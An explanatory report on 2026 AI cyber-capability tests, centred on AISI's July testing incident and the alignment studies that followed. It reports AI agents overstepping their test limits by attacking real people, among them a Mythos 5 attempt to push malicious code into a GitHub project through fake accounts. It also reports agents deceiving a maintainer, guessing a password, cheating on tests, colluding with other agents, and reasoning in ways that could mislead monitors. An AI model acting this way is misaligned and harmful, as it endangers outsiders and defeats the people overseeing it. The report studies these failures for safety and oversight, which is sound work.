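In September 2026, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study by the security firm Irregular with OpenAI, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's Zero Energy result, reported two months later, in which the same model took over a hardened network in every run that finished.

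Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Like Zero Energy, it has no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown weaknesses in a widely used database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. Neither model solved any challenge in "Elite", the hardest of the four categories. The categories reflect predicted difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges (39%) than of the "Medium" ones (30%).

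Irregular does not define "fully hardened", but its browser example suggests a demanding standard. The testers had disabled the browser's sandbox, which confines malicious code, and Irregular notes that a complete attack on an ordinary browser would need a way out of it. By "fully hardened", Irregular may therefore mean a single product with every layer of protection switched on. Zero Energy is hardened differently. Its designers combined standard products according to good security practice, and an attacker could look for weaknesses in any of those products or in how they fitted together. If this reading of Irregular's term is right, both findings can be true, because a model might fail against one fully protected product and still find a way through a well-run network.

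Irregular also tested the models on tasks it classes as evasion, a skill that Zero Energy largely left out. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although GPT-6 Astra was far ahead on FrontierCyber. If the evasion tasks are a fair test of avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra's advantage might be smaller on a network with defenders.

The meaning of "hardened" also affects how OpenAI classifies its models. A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, if it meets either of two tests. The first is whether it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is whether it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". AISI said that Zero Energy supported a Critical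 rating for both Astra models, and its evidence fits the second test. Irregular's finding is more relevant to the first, so it does not refute the Critical rating.

### The NCSC's call to reassess risk

The NCSC responded to AISI's results on the day they were published, 1 December. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to reassess their defences. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic security standards, but it expected such attacks to be detectable. It warned against treating the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the post at length.

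That estimate goes beyond what the range could show. Haigh based it on the level of security that the NCSC usually sees in companies, according to *OpenAI Cracks the Hardest "Hacker Exam" in Five Hours* (Chen, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The NCSC is well placed to judge ordinary company security, but it also helped to review Zero Energy, so its response is not an independent check on the test.

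The NCSC said that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It advised organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet, fix flaws in the rest within hours instead of days, and retire old equipment that they can no longer maintain. Haigh said that the measures were familiar but the urgency was new. The router fault let the models bypass internet-facing systems, which are the NCSC's first priority, so the case for that priority rests mainly on other evidence, such as the growing number of flaws that AI helps people to find.

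The NCSC had made that case a month earlier. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported a speech by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, who said AI was exposing weaknesses organisations had tolerated for too long. Software suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

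The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach similar cyber abilities during 2027, because they trail the best closed models by about four to six months. An early sign of this came in July, when Kimi K3 succeeded once on one of the institute's simulated company networks.

### OpenAI, the press and outside experts

OpenAI did not dispute the result. According to Thesis9, the company told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The company said it had then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. OpenAI's safety document, published on 17 November, had already rated the model Critical. Approved security professionals can use a more permissive version, which OpenAI monitors.

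According to Chen, the April result set off a first wave of concern about AI and cyber attacks. Two British ministers cited the institute's tests in an open letter to businesses that month. In December, much of the press focused on how quickly AI had beaten the new range, as in Kovacs's (2026) headline, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, encouraged this emphasis in a post on X: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

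Some headlines presented the numbers less carefully. The five hours in Shanklin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, was the time of the fastest of 12 runs, about a third of the median. Chen's article compared the five hours with the five months that experts had spent on the range. Thesis9 objected that this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would need the time a human team takes to break into Zero Energy.

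Neither Chen nor Thesis9 quoted an independent security researcher on the findings. Both relied on AISI, the NCSC and OpenAI for their assessments, and Thesis9 took most of its caveats from AISI. Irregular's study is an outside test of one of the same models, but it used different targets and OpenAI took part. AISI has not yet reported Zero Energy results for any other company's models.

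## The July 2026 testing incident and outside criticism

In July 2026, AISI was still giving models open internet access in its cyber tests, and some of them used it against real people and organisations. AISI calls these actions "unsanctioned" because they went beyond what the test allowed. The models that took over Zero Energy had no internet access.

According to AISI's 4 August *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times while comparing a new range with an existing one. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

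### An attack on a real software project

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. The agent created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent had not properly checked whether the project was connected to its task. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called the problem an honest mistake and tried to add the code again, but the maintainer refused it.

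Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and the testers stopped every run within an hour. Until then, the outcome had depended on people outside the institute, including the maintainer and a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

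The testers had allowed the internet access, so no agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI also reports that no agent attacked AISI's own systems. But according to XenoSpectrum's summary of Anthropic's review of eight other runs, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of them. Both accounts could be true if that computer was inside the sandbox.

### How often did it happen?

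Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions occurred in one of its 35 runs (3%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

The 95% Wilson intervals are 11–35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5–15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. But both calculations assume that the runs were independent, and some agents built on what others had left behind. If one agent creates an account and three later agents use it, four runs count as affected even though only one agent began the activity.

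In some runs, errors in the test instructions also barred agents from the part of the network that the intended solution required, so an agent that followed the rules could not succeed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 received these faulty instructions in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of them. These ten runs are separate from the ten with unsanctioned internet activity. Some agents acted against outsiders even when their instructions were correct, so the errors do not fully explain the agents' behaviour. The 21% and 3% figures apply to one challenge with particular faults, and neither is a general rate of misbehaviour.

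### AISI's account of the causes

AISI attributes the incident partly to the agent and partly to choices its testers made. The agent kept looking for a way to finish a hard task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and given agents internet access to match the conditions of a capable human attacker and to let agents download tools. They had not told agents to stay off the rest of the internet or to avoid manipulating people, because they had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. They also had no system designed to monitor tests as they ran.

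The institute had accepted these risks with earlier, weaker models. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

AISI had some warning before the incident. In April, it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models AISI examined for cheating broke the rules in some cyber tests. AISI published that finding on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action. It therefore knew that models would break a test's rules, though it had never seen them target real people.

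AISI stresses that the public cannot use these models in the form it tested, but some organisations may have a version of Mythos 5 close to the one it tested. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers the model only to invited organisations doing defensive security work, but supplies it without the safety filters built into Fable 5, its generally available model.

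### From the pause to new controls

On 28 July AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. It also began checking for earlier unnoticed incidents, and had scanned about 40,000 past test transcripts by the time of iTnews's report.

In August the institute promised network controls that would let an agent reach only what a test needs. Staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. New monitoring would flag or block forbidden actions as they happened, and extra checks would confirm that each task had a permitted solution. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. According to Anthropic, open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's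 cyber tests by 23 October.

Tests of new models had restarted by then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test run before the model's public release and without a connection to any real service. Another AI system simulated the whole network, inventing a response to each of the model's commands.

The new controls can make tests less realistic. Real attackers can use the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model could do for them. AISI hopes finer controls will keep most of the realism.

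### Did Mythos 5 know that its target was real?

In August AISI could not say whether Mythos 5 had understood that it was acting against real people. The model had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate studies that treated the incident as a failure of alignment. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

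In AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. They summarised the record of the run up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, as the original test did when a record grew too long. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed such an attack.

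After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise those three failures, but the explicit ban stopped the attack in the other 22 samples, while evidence about the victim had stopped none. The absence of that instruction in July may therefore have mattered a good deal. However, the replays tested a ban only in a summary, not in the original instructions, and the two are not quite the same.

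The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument, and every one they saw supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 used bad arguments of these kinds more often than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

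Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task. Their results fit that description, because the attacks continued whatever the model learned about its target. But the evidence comes from the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The replays were also simulations, so the model was correct when it called the maintainer simulated in those runs.

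Such reasoning could also weaken the live monitoring AISI has promised. After a separate incident in which Mythos 5 acted against outsiders, Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor that checks each action against the rules of the test would be harder to mislead.

### Would other models do the same?

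Six of the seven models in the replay study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

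| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
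| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail. A more capable model with the same tendencies might therefore try.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did this much more often. To tell the two explanations apart, testers would need scenarios that the newer models do not recognise as tests.

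GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly concluded that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. Its attacks still broke the rules it had been given, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says that nothing is real.

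### Criticism of the institute as a tester

The incident led to criticism that AISI had run dangerous tests without containing them. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" with the models' safety filters off. The Record, a security news site, described the incident as one of several that had raised doubts about containment across the industry and questions about liability and disclosure.

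AISI replies that open internet access and disabled safeguards were common practice in such tests. Other testers had failures too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after a configuration error in an outside company's test environment connected them to the internet. AISI, by contrast, opened the connection deliberately, so its failure was one of judgement. Common practice explains that choice, but the maintainer had never agreed to the risk. AISI now accepts the main point, writing that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

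Anthropic did not publicly blame the institute. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely and said it looked forward to working with AISI on the investigation.

That cooperation also shows how much the institute depends on developers. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which rewards finished tasks contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack information about the model's training. Anthropic has that information, and AISI relies on companies to share it. AISI has still published unwelcome findings, though outsiders cannot see what it may have chosen not to publish. It reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier models, and it did not adopt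 Anthropic's more favourable explanation for the improvement in newer Claude models.

A review by someone other than the tester and the developer would help. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR do one, and by October it was sharing the transcripts. As of 25 November, no such review appeared in AISI's list of blog posts. METR is outside the institute but has worked with the Taskforce.

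The business magazine Raconteur had earlier criticised AISI's transparency, pointing out that it had tested 22 anonymised models but published only two detailed evaluations. That count is out of date, since the institute published results for several named models in 2026. AISI still does not let outsiders check its private tasks, so that developers cannot tailor models to them. This secrecy can also let mistakes go unnoticed, such as the faulty instructions in July. An outside reviewer with access to the tasks might have noticed that some had no permitted solution.
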